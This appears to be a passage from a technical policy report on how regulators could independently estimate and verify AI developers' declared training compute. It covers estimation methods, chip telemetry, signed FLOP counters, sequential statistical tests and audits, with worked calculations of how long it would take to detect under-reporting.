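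If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, anyone can estimate its training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. This rule omits some of the work in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to others in the text, and the omitted work grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the rule with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

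The difference is only 6 per cent, well inside the European Commission's 30 per cent margin, but it recurs in every model with a similar design. An honest declaration of 4.06 × 10²⁵ would have a residual of +0.07 against the simple rule, while a developer that left out 6 per cent of its compute every time would match the rule's estimate. The regulator can avoid this error by using the detailed formula if it knows the model's design and the lengths of the training texts.

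The rule can produce much larger errors for other designs. It should count only the parameters used for each token, which in a mixture-of-experts model are only some of the total. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, a regulator that counts all of them gets an estimate ten times too high. Parameters that the developer keeps fixed during a stage of training also require about four operations per token instead of six.

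These estimates are independent only if the regulator can check the inputs. With access to the finished model, it can count the parameters but not the training tokens. If a developer understates its tokens by a fifth in its documentation and calculates its declaration from the same false number, the estimate and the declaration both fall by a fifth, so the residual is zero.

### Counting chips and hours

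Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a public database of notable AI models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the database, works through the case of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer said that one large version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 days of time on V100 chips. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic, for which a V100's peak speed is 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second, and a utilisation of 30 per cent:

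2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The assumed number format and utilisation can both be wrong. Halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed, so a wrong guess about the format can change the estimate by a factor of two, or 0.69 on the natural-log scale. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical utilisation for large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent for language models. If each range covers 90 per cent of cases, the standard deviation on the same scale is 0.16 for the narrower range and 0.33 for the wider.

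Most of this error is constant for a given developer, which tends to use the same chips and software for successive models. More reports would therefore do little to correct a wrong guess about the developer's utilisation. The random part of the error seems to be small. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures every three hours lowered utilisation by only about 1 per cent during the training of Llama 3. Processing speed in the same project varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

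Erben and colleagues report that the two methods' estimates differ by at most a factor of two on models with enough public information to compare them, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. If a factor of two corresponds to two standard deviations, the difference between the methods has a standard deviation of 0.35 in natural-log units. If the methods' errors are also independent and equally large, each error has a standard deviation of about 0.25.

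### Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges

Leading developers often publish neither parameter counts nor chip-hours. Epoch AI then has to rely on weaker evidence, and it labels each entry in its database with one of three 90 per cent ranges. The last column converts each range into a standard deviation.

| Label | 90% range | When it applies | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer reported the details, or only utilisation is unknown | 0.67 |
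| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Further details are ambiguous, such as the number format | 1.40 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Training time and hardware are mostly guesses | 2.09 |

Even the narrowest range is more than twice as wide as the base example assumes. If all the error were random, a regulator whose estimates had a standard deviation of 0.67 would need about five times as many reports. The labels may overstate the error in compute, because each one describes whichever is least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size. Epoch AI's guide does not compare past estimates with figures that developers later disclosed, so the ranges are judgements rather than measured error rates.

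A regulator also could not simply take its independent estimates from this database, because Epoch AI enters the developer's own figure when one is reported. The residual would then be close to zero whether or not that figure was true.

When other details are scarce, Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. It fits a curve of score against training compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. If a developer has unusually efficient methods, its models get high scores from little compute, so the estimates will be too high every time and the developer's honest declarations will look too low. Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency, but a regulator would have to know the developer's efficiency to choose which models to include.

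### Power capacity, satellite images and chip sales

Outsiders can also estimate how much computing a company could do. Satellite images show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and electrical connections, which indicate how much power it can use. To convert between power and chips, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. An Nvidia H100 chip, rated at 700 watts, therefore accounts for about 1,380 watts of a site's power, and a site with 100 megawatts can run about 73,000 of them.

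At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in four days. In a year they could complete about 90 runs of that size, or one such run and much other work. An estimate of capacity therefore sets an upper limit on a model's training compute, but the limit is usually far too high to test a declaration.

Chip sales and spending also do not show how much computing power went into a particular model. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an estimate that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Another study estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. These estimates are useful for identifying who has large amounts of computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images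 as a supplement to more robust methods.

Errors in estimates of a site's capacity are largely constant, since the buildings and chips change slowly. The share of capacity a company devotes to training can change quickly, so errors in estimating it are harder to classify as either random or constant.

### Model FLOP, hardware FLOP and recomputation

A regulator can estimate training compute more accurately with records or measurements from the data centre. Cloud companies already keep data on their customers' chip use for billing. Erben and colleagues suggest checking declarations against those data, but note that the data give only an upper bound on the size of a training run. A developer could also divide a run between several providers, and some providers have close ties to the developers they serve.

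Even an exact count of chip-hours does not give the number of operations. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. Around 50 per cent is already common in training.

Utilisation also has two definitions, one based on model FLOP and the other on hardware FLOP. Model FLOP are the operations that the calculation requires, each counted once. Hardware FLOP are all the operations that the chips perform, including any parts of the forward pass that they repeat to save memory.

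In the earlier example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP, the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Suppose the run used 7.02 million hours of H100 time. At the peak speed of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second, the chips could have performed

7.02 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Hardware FLOP utilisation is therefore 1.5/2.5 = 60 per cent and model FLOP utilisation is 1.0/2.5 = 40 per cent. If the developer declares model FLOP, a regulator that measures 1.5 × 10²⁵ hardware FLOP must divide by 1.5, the ratio of hardware to model FLOP, before comparing its measurement with the declaration.

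A verifier that does not know the ratio can only narrow the run's model FLOP to a range. Repeating the model's whole prediction step once adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, which gives a ratio of 8/6 = 1.33. Ratios between 1 and 1.33 would put the run's model FLOP between 1.13 and 1.5 × 10²⁵. The declaration of 10²⁵ would look too low even at the bottom of that range, so the developer would have to show from its code that it repeated more than one full prediction step. If all ratios from 1 to 1.33 are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, this uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.08 and stays constant as long as the developer uses the same method.

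### Three options for compute accounting

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to check whether declared work accounts for everything the chips did. In option A, the verifier counts the hours in which chips were active, for example with electricity meters on each server, and compares them with

chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × model FLOP utilisation)

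For the run above, the declared compute accounts for all 7.02 million hours at 40 per cent utilisation. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent, the declared compute accounts for only 5.6 million hours, leaving 1.4 million unexplained. Under the same assumption, the verifier would estimate training compute at 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The residual would then be −0.22, the same as if the developer had left out a fifth of its compute.

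For option B, the verifier estimates hardware FLOP from the chips' power draw P(t):

hardware FLOP = ∫ P(t) × (operations per joule at time t) dt

It compares the result with

hardware FLOP explained = declared model FLOP × (hardware FLOP utilisation / model FLOP utilisation)

If the chips in the example drew 700 watts on average, they used 4.9 gigawatt-hours and performed about 8.5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. Multiplying the two gives the 1.5 × 10²⁵ hardware FLOP. Even if the meter reading is accurate, the number of operations per joule depends on the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and cooling. If the verifier's value for operations per joule is 10 per cent too high, its compute estimates for all similar runs will also be 10 per cent too high. A single meter for the whole site is cheaper than one for each chip, but roughly half of the energy it records goes to other equipment.

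In option C, the verifier again counts active chip-hours, but it accepts only those whose physical pattern fits a workload it has already verified:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the expected physical signature

The signature can be a pattern of power use or data traffic over time. The verifier then doesn't have to guess the utilisation, but it needs to know what signature each declared workload should produce on that hardware. To find out, it might have to run the workload on similar chips of its own.

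These options were designed to detect hidden work, so their assumptions are deliberately biased in one direction. In option A, for instance, the verifier assumes high utilisation so that the operator cannot gain spare compute by running more efficiently than expected. An honest but inefficient developer may then be unable to account for all its chip-hours. A sequential test needs the most accurate estimate available, because any such bias becomes a constant error in the residuals.

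Compute accounting does make under-declaration harder in one respect. A developer that declares too little compute for a model has to attribute the undeclared chip-hours to something else, such as experiments or serving users, to make its accounts balance.

The verifier can also test the declared work by rerunning a random sample of it. Developers save snapshots during training, and the verifier can repeat the training between two neighbouring snapshots and count the operations. Multiplying this count by the number of intervals gives an estimate that does not depend on utilisation. The estimate is probably accurate to within a few per cent for the stages of training that the developer discloses, but the verifier has no snapshots to sample from stages the developer leaves out. The verifier would also need secure computers to handle the developer's code and data.

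### Separating training from experiments and serving users

The weakest part of any estimate based on a company's total compute is the share that went into the declared model. Suppose a developer's chips perform 100 units of work in a year, with 50 used to serve users, 30 for experiments and 20 to train the model. If the regulator subtracts the other uses from the total but estimates serving at 45, it will put training at 25. Because serving uses 2.5 times as much compute as training, the 10 per cent error in serving becomes a 25 per cent error in training, and an honest declaration of 20 gets a residual of −0.22. If the estimates for serving and experiments have independent errors of 10 per cent each, the estimate for training has an error of about 29 per cent.

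The share of compute that goes to training can also change over time. A regulator might assume that training always takes 20 per cent of a developer's compute. If the developer gains users and the true share falls to 15 per cent, its honest declarations will have residuals of −0.29, the same as if it had begun under-reporting its training compute by a quarter.

There is little public information on how developers split their compute between uses. Erben and colleagues state that discarded experiments consume significant compute but do not give a percentage. They wrote in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared details of its training methods or compute allocation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, but this total combines different uses.

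Even better meters cannot always distinguish an experiment from a stage of the final training run, because the two can involve identical operations. They differ in whether the result became part of the declared model, which only the developer's records can show. Current tools also cannot measure each program's utilisation separately when several programs run on one chip at the same time.

### Identifying training from chip readings

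Chips produce readings that help to separate training from serving. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They sampled these readings once a second on nine chip models. When operators did not disguise their work, the classifier's accuracy was 98.21 per cent, plus or minus 0.84 percentage points. It missed 1.1 per cent of training and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of other work as training.

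These small errors matter when training is a minority of the work. If it takes up 20 per cent of chip time, the classifier would report

0.989 × 20% + 0.0306 × 80% ≈ 22.2%

An estimate based on that share would be 11 per cent too high. The regulator can correct for the error rates if they are the same in the developer's data centre as in the tests. If they differ, part of the error will remain in every estimate.

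The classifier also identifies only the type of work. It does not count operations or determine which model the chips were training, so it cannot distinguish a final training run from an experiment. Reinforcement learning adds ambiguity because the model generates many answers during training, which resembles serving users.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the operator's own software reads the counters on today's chips, so it could invent values or replay readings from permitted work. Instead of using the counters, they clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single H200 chip. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI computation with 97 per cent accuracy from five-second recordings of undisguised work. A regulator could own such a probe, but would need access to the data centre and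 a way to stop the operator from tampering with the probe.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how a chip responds to timing and memory tests, because current chips offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust. The responses show whether a chip is busy, which could help verify chip-hours, but they would not provide a count of training FLOP.

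### Signed counters and FLOP logs

A more direct solution would be a chip that reports its own operations in a form the operator cannot alter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" attached to each AI chip. It could read the chip's performance counters, which can include FLOP counts, and check them against power use and network traffic. It would then issue a certificate with a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The developer could prove how much compute it had used without revealing its model or data.

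A sealed enclosure would have to protect the processor and its key. For readings to be trustworthy, Rahman and Tajdari similarly require that the operator cannot alter the counters as the monitor reads them, replace the data on its way to the regulator, or swap the monitoring software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes verifiable reports of compute use, and lists tamper resistance, privacy and long lead times as open problems.

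None of these papers describes a signed FLOP log in commercial use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the processor into new chips would take one to four years, and that those chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in training leading models. If a manufacturer began in December 2026, most such training would be running on chips with the processor by some point between 2030 and 2034.

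Retrofitting existing chips would be faster. The processor could plug into a spare server slot or replace the component that connects each chip to the network. Another option is software, such as Nvidia's Confidential Computing feature, which can help produce a signed record of the programs a chip runs. In April 2025 this feature worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne think this limited security may still be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat the system.

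*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026, working draft) proposes another retrofit. Devices on the network cables would record the data that chips exchange and give the verifier a signed fingerprint of each record. The verifier could later choose records at random and check the originals inside a secure room. Cankaya argues that total training FLOP are too coarse a measure to detect secret AI development. The total is what matters for compute declarations, but the records could help with the split, because they would link each piece of work to a particular chip and time.

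*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research before anyone could use them. It also stressed that giving inspectors more access, such as visits to data centres, can often make up for missing technology.

A signed counter would remove most errors in chip-hours, utilisation and power conversion. But if it counts hardware FLOP, the regulator still has to correct for recomputation and determine which operations belonged to the declared model.

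### Plausible sizes of random and systematic error

The table gives values on the logarithmic scale, where 0.10 is an error of about 10 per cent. The values for Epoch AI's ranges assume that random and systematic error have equal variance. The rows for data centre access assume that the regulator knows which work belonged to the model. If the regulator has to infer this by subtracting other uses from the total, that adds an error that could be around 0.3. Detecting the 20 per cent omission in the base example requires a systematic error below 0.076.

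| Source of the estimate | Random error (σ) | Systematic error (σ_b) | Measured or assumed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Published parameters and tokens, simple rule | 0.02 | 0.07 | σ_b calculated for one model; σ assumed |
| Published chip-hours, guessed utilisation | 0.15 | 0.20 | Total based on a measured comparison of methods; division assumed |
| Epoch AI, "Confident" | 0.47 | 0.47 | Total is Epoch AI's judgement; division assumed |
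| Epoch AI, "Likely" | 0.99 | 0.99 | Total is Epoch AI's judgement; division assumed |
| Epoch AI, "Speculative" | 1.48 | 1.48 | Total is Epoch AI's judgement; division assumed |
| Power capacity or satellite images | 0.50 | 0.70 | Both assumed |
| Metered chip-hours (option A) | 0.05 | 0.16 | σ_b based on the reported utilisation range of 30–50%; σ assumed |
| Chip-hours sorted by telemetry | 0.05 | 0.19 | Classifier's error measured on undisguised work; its effect here and σ assumed |
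| Power meters on chips (option B) | 0.05 | 0.13 | Both assumed |
| Repeating a sample of the training run | 0.03 | 0.05 | Both assumed |
| Signed counters of hardware FLOP | 0.01 | 0.08 | Both assumed; σ_b reflects unknown recomputation |

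## A worked calculation for developers' declarations

Nobody has published detection times for compute declarations, so this section applies the earlier formulas to a hypothetical reporting regime. Unless the text names a source, every detection time, probability and detection limit here is an original calculation from assumed values.

In this regime, ten developers declare their training compute for each quarter. A regulator independently estimates the same amount under the same counting rule. An honest developer's residuals follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ. A dishonest developer leaves out the same fraction m of its compute from the first report onward. The regulator runs a separate SPRT for each developer, designed for the true value of m, with a 5 per cent chance of flagging an honest developer and a 10 per cent chance of clearing a dishonest one. At first,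 the calculation also assumes that successive residuals are independent and that the estimates contain no constant error.

Assuming quarterly reports favors the regulator, because a large developer might provide only one or two independent reports a year under the EU's present rules. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies tell the US government twice a year how many FLOP each customer used, after checking the figures against the chip-hours they billed. With two independent reports a year instead of four, every delay below would double.

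### Expected time to detection

With these error rates, the average number of reports until the test ends is

reports = 4.75 × σ²/δ², where δ = −ln(1 − m)

For the base example (m = 20%, σ = 0.3), the middle case in the next table, this again gives 8.6 reports, or a little over two years.

| Compute left out (m) | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9.6 reports (2.4 years) | 38.5 reports (9.6 years) | 154 reports (39 years) |
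| 20% | 2.1 reports (6 months) | 8.6 reports (2.1 years) | 34 reports (8.6 years) |
| 40% | 0.4 reports | 1.6 reports (5 months) | 6.6 reports (1.6 years) |

The averages include the one test in ten that wrongly clears the developer. A regulator with poor estimates would need almost nine years to detect an omission that one with good estimates would detect in six months.

An average of 0.4 reports is impossible, because a test needs at least one. Wald's approximation gives averages that are too low here because it ignores overshoot, which is large when a single report carries so much evidence. Direct calculation gives averages of about 1.2 reports instead of 0.4, 2.8 instead of 1.6, and 3.4 instead of 2.1.

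Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's boundaries do not strictly guarantee either error rate, only that the two rates add up to no more than intended, here 15 per cent, and that the false-alarm rate stays below α/(1 − β), here 5.6 per cent. Fischer and Ramdas adjust the test after each report to make use of the overshoot. In simulations of a test with no lower boundary, this reduced the average amount of data needed by 3.4 to 11.8 per cent, and the strongest signals had the largest savings. That would shorten a two-year wait by at most three months.

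### Adding correlation

If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of φ = 0.5, each report provides about a third as much evidence. The average delay in the middle case then grows from about 2 years to about 6.5, and all the other delays in the table also roughly triple.

The correlation could easily be higher, because a six-month training run would appear in two or three quarterly declarations. With a correlation of 0.71, the value used earlier for reports three months apart, detection in the middle case would take about 12.5 years.

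### Ten developers at once

A 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each developer is too high for a regulator that tests ten. If all ten are honest and their residuals are independent of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate equally among the developers, which gives each developer's test a rate of 0.5 per cent. The upper boundary rises from 2.89 to ln(0.90/0.005) = 5.19. The middle case then takes about 16 reports, or 4 years, if the reports are independent, and about 12 years at φ = 0.5.

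Dividing the rate in this way limits the chance of any false accusation to 5 per cent even when all ten developers' residuals are correlated, for instance because the regulator has misjudged a chip that they all use. But this limit holds only if each test has the right error rate on its own, which it would not if the estimates had a constant error.

Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses*, describe a less strict method, the sequential Holm procedure. Each time the regulator flags a developer, the procedure divides the permitted false alarms among the remaining tests. In this regime, the boundary is 5.19 for the first developer flagged. It then falls to 5.09 for the other nine, to 4.50 once the regulator has flagged five, and to 2.89 for the last developer. If only one or two developers under-declare, the procedure saves almost no time.

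Bartroff and Song's procedure can also limit the chance of missing any dishonest developer. If the regulator caps that chance at 10 per cent across all ten developers, detection in the middle case takes about 19 reports instead of 16. Clearing an honest developer takes about 16 reports instead of 8, because the lower boundary moves much further away.

These figures cover only one test per developer. If a regulator clears an honest developer after about two years and then starts a new test, it could falsely accuse that developer in the new test. Over ten years it would complete about five rounds of testing, with a roughly 22 per cent chance of falsely accusing at least one of the ten developers.

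A CUSUM suits continuous monitoring better. With an allowance of k = 0.37 and a boundary of about h = 9.2, ten honest developers would together have a 5 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm in ten years. Detecting a 20 per cent omission would then take about 24 reports on average.

| Monitoring arrangement (m = 20%, σ = 0.3) | Independent reports | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One developer, one SPRT | 2.1 years | 6.4 years |
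| Ten developers, one SPRT each, 5% chance of any false accusation | 4 years | 12 years |
| Ten developers, CUSUMs, 5% chance of any false alarm in ten years | 6 years | 18 years |

### How much training compute grows in the meantime

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of fourfold to sixfold. At the central rate, training compute grows about 30-fold in the 2.1 years that detection takes on average when the regulator tests one developer, and 625-fold in the 4 years needed when it tests ten. Across the range of growth rates, the 4-year increase is between 256-fold and about 1,300-fold.

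Extending the trend over 12 years gives growth of more than 200 million times, which is not a plausible forecast. A 12-year test would almost certainly outlast its original threshold, counting rules and chip types. Even two years is long enough for a developer's hardware to change, since Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about that time. New hardware can shift the constant error in the regulator's estimates.

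Growth also concentrates the missing compute in recent reports. If a developer's quarterly compute grows fivefold a year, leaving out a fifth of one quarter's compute hides as much as the developer used in the same quarter a year earlier. If it leaves out the same share every quarter for four years, about 80 per cent of the missing compute dates from the last year. A regulator that can get better measurements for only some reports should therefore start with the newest.

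### What constant errors do to these results

Even a small constant error in the regulator's estimates can make honest developers much more likely to be flagged. Suppose the regulator runs the ten tests designed for the middle case, but its estimates for each developer contain a constant error that varies between developers with a standard deviation of σ_b = 0.1. If the regulator ignores these errors, an honest developer's chance of being flagged rises from 0.5 to about 11 per cent. If the errors are independent between developers, the chance of falsely flagging at least one of ten honest developers is about two in three.

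If a regulator tests ten developers and restores the intended false-alarm rate, it can reliably detect only shifts of at least 3.86σ_b, compared with 2.93σ_b for one developer. The threshold is higher because the regulator must allow for the most unfavourable error among the ten.

Published estimates of companies' computing capacity suggest how large σ_b might be without access to data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates leading developers' capacity at the end of 2025 in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The 90 per cent ranges are 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI, 0.84 to 1.72 million for Anthropic, 1.01 to 2.55 million for Google DeepMind and 0.61 to 1.64 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio of each range's upper end to its lower end by 3.29 gives a standard deviation.

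In the next table, the first four values of σ_b come from the previous section and the other four from these ranges. The last two columns show the smallest omission that the regulator could detect 90 per cent of the time with unlimited reports, if all the uncertainty is constant.

| Basis of the estimate | σ_b | Testing one developer | Testing ten developers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeating a sample of the training run | 0.05 | 14% | 18% |
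| Signed counters of hardware FLOP | 0.08 | 21% | 27% |
| Metered chip-hours | 0.16 | 37% | 46% |
| Published chip-hours, guessed utilisation | 0.20 | 44% | 54% |
| Outside estimate of OpenAI's capacity | 0.17 | 39% | 48% |
| Outside estimate of Anthropic's capacity | 0.22 | 47% | 57% |
| Outside estimate of Google DeepMind's capacity | 0.28 | 56% | 66% |
| Outside estimate of Meta Superintelligence Labs' capacity | 0.30 | 59% | 69% |

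With ten developers, only repeating a sample of the training run makes it feasible to detect a 20 per cent omission. The rows based on capacity are optimistic because they leave out the uncertainty about how much of that capacity each company uses for training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes the figures for Meta and Google DeepMind as especially uncertain. Both labs belong to larger companies that also use AI chips for other purposes, such as recommending content and advertisements.

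The errors also vary over time. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity in two ways, from its disclosed electrical power and from its reported spending on cloud computing. The spending method gave a figure 32 per cent higher than the power method for the end of 2024, though the ranges overlap, and 6 per cent lower a year later. If a regulator's estimates drifted that much in the opposite direction, an honest developer's residuals would fall by 0.33, as if it had started to leave out 28 per cent of its compute. A CUSUM would register this drift as a change in the developer's behaviour.

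### Comparing developers with one another

How much a comparison between developers helps depends on how much of the error they share. Write g for the error common to all ten and b_i for the error specific to developer i. That developer's residual in any quarter is

r_i = ln(1 − m_i) + g + b_i + u_i

where u_i is the random error. Subtracting the average residual of the other nine developers removes g but adds a little noise, because their own errors do not cancel entirely. The variance of the remaining errors is 10/9 of what each developer's specific errors alone would produce.

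Suppose the constant error has a standard deviation, σ_b, of 0.20, and the common error accounts for four-fifths of its variance. The subtraction reduces the standard deviation to 0.094. The smallest omission that the regulator can detect then falls from 54 to about 30 per cent when it tests all ten developers, and from 44 to 24 per cent when it tests one. A 20 per cent omission is still too small to detect.

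The comparison cannot reveal an omission common to all ten developers, and it loses power even if only some of them under-declare. If three of the other nine leave out 20 per cent, the shift that reveals a fourth developer doing the same is two-thirds as large, and the regulator needs more than twice as many reports to detect it. Honest developers would also appear to declare too much. Using the median of the other nine instead of their average reduces this distortion as long as most of them are honest.

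Differences in hardware can also make honest developers appear to under-report. Suppose five developers use one type of chip and five use another, and the regulator overestimates the speed of the first type by 20 per cent. Every honest developer with those chips has a residual of −0.18. Four of the nine developers it is compared with have the same error, so subtracting their average residual removes only four-ninths of it. The remaining −0.10 looks like a 10 per cent omission. The regulator could compare only developers that use the same chip, but then each would have just four others for comparison.

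According to Epoch AI, OpenAI mainly uses Nvidia chips, while Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI reuses some of its assumptions about OpenAI's Nvidia chips in its estimate for Anthropic, so an error in those assumptions would partly cancel when the two developers are compared. But Epoch AI also assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about half of Anthropic's power in late 2025, and the efficiency of those chips is a separate source of error.

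Evidence about the relative size of two companies can also conflict. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much data centre capacity as OpenAI at the end of 2025, measured by power. Yet Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing that year was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons for the gap, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. On the logarithmic scale, the two ratios differ by 0.58, more than the shift from omitting 40 per cent of a developer's compute.

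### A developer that knows the test

A developer that knows how the test works could exploit its slowness in detecting small, steady omissions. With σ = 0.3, an SPRT designed for an omission of 5 per cent would need about 163 independent reports, or 41 years, even for a single developer. But omissions that small can hide only a model whose true training compute is less than about 5 per cent above the threshold. The test is therefore still useful if it limits a cautious developer to small omissions.

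A single large false report also gives a sequential test little evidence. If a developer leaves out half its compute once, that report adds about 1.44 to the running total in the middle case, far below the boundary of 5.19. Each later honest report subtracts about 0.28 on average, so about five of them cancel the increase.

A regulator can add a separate check for extreme single reports. If it accepts a 1 per cent chance of at least one false alarm across the year's 40 declarations, it can flag only reports that are at least about 65 per cent below its estimate. This check would catch a single report that omits half the compute about 12 per cent of the time. Better estimates would help far more than a looser limit on false alarms. With σ = 0.15 and the same false-alarm rate, the check would catch that report about 87 per cent of the time.

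Keeping the independent estimates confidential would also help. Even if the regulator publishes its test and boundaries, a developer that does not know the estimates cannot calculate its own residuals or tell how close it is to an alarm. But after an alarm, the regulator would have to disclose enough for the developer to challenge the finding.

### Random audits

Audits can catch both steady and one-off omissions, because an inspector who examines a declaration's underlying records does not need a long series of declarations. Suppose the regulator audits each declaration with 10 per cent probability, or about four audits a year across the ten developers. If an audit always finds a 20 per cent omission, a developer that under-declares every time will be caught after 10 reports on average, or 2.5 years. The SPRTs for ten developers take 4 years to catch it, and 12 years if φ = 0.5.

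About two and a half audits a year would match the SPRTs' average of 4 years. If an audit finds the omission only half the time, the regulator would need five a year. Correlated residuals and constant errors in outside estimates do not affect these figures, but falsified or incomplete records would. The chance of catching a single false report is no higher than the audit rate, so a regulator might audit models declared just below a threshold more often.

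Audits also make the sequential test better by reducing σ_b. Each audit reveals the true compute of one training run, which the regulator can compare with its own estimate. If the audits themselves have an error of 5 per cent, the uncertainty about a developer's constant error after n audits is

1/√[1/σ_b² + n/(σ² + 0.05²)]

The next table starts from σ_b = 0.20 and shows the smallest omission the regulator can detect when it tests ten developers with unlimited reports.

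| Audited runs per developer | σ_b left (σ = 0.3) | Smallest omission | σ_b left (σ = 0.15) | Smallest omission |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.20 | 54% | 0.20 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 48% | 0.12 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 37% | 0.07 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.09 | 31% | 0.05 | 19% |

This kind of learning is slow. With four audits a year spread across ten developers, each developer would take 20 years to reach eight audits, and some of the early results would describe chips it no longer used. Audits would reduce σ_b faster if the inspectors also measured the cause of the error, such as the share of peak speed that the developer's chips achieve.

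Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a power reading cannot rule out. With power readings alone, hidden work could in the worst case reach 1.16 times the machine's capacity for its declared type of work. When the verifier could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, and other restrictions applied, the limit fell to as low as 0.059 times that capacity. They assumed a perfect meter, so the improvement came entirely from knowing more about the work, and longer observation would not have achieved it.

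Inspectors can sample chips instead of declarations. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. An inspector who finds one can require the developer to produce the matching training records. Shavit calculates how many chips to inspect for a 90 per cent chance of catching, within 30 days of its end, a run at least twice as large as a chosen limit. A developer with 100,000 chips would need about 770 inspections a year for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 60 for a limit of 1.3 × 10²⁶.

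These inspections could reveal a training stage that a developer left out of its records, which an audit of the records alone might miss. The number of inspections needed is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the run, so finding an omitted stage a fifth as large would take about five times as many. The method would also require chips with tamper-resistant software that records the fingerprints.

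### What an alarm could justify

How strongly an alarm indicates under-reporting depends mainly on the constant error in the estimates. Suppose the regulator initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer leaves out a fifth of its compute and a 90 per cent chance that it reports honestly. If the estimates contain no constant error, an alarm at the boundary for ten developers raises the chance of under-reporting to about 95 per cent. With an unrecognised constant error of σ_b = 0.1, an alarm raises it only to about 44 per cent, so the developer is still more likely to be honest.

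An alarm alone therefore justifies questions but not a penalty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous evidence, beginning with a request for clarification. The regulator could ask the developer which activities it counted, what utilisation it assumed and whether either had changed. The answers might explain the whole shortfall, for example if the developer correctly left out recomputation that the regulator's estimate included. Arms control treaties have used permanent expert commissions so that the parties can settle similar misunderstandings routinely.

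If the answers don't explain the shortfall, a focused inspection is reasonable. The inspectors could check the records for the reports with the lowest residuals and for a few chosen at random. They could also repeat parts of a training run or interview the staff who prepared the figures. An inspection accurate to 5 per cent would settle most cases quickly, since a 20 per cent omission would be more than four standard errors from an honest declaration. Inspections are expensive for the developer too, which gives it a reason to prepare its declarations carefully.

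Shavit treats refusing an inspection as an indication of guilt in itself, as in financial audits. That is reasonable only if the developer had agreed to such inspections or the law requires them, and if the inspectors can protect the developer's trade secrets.

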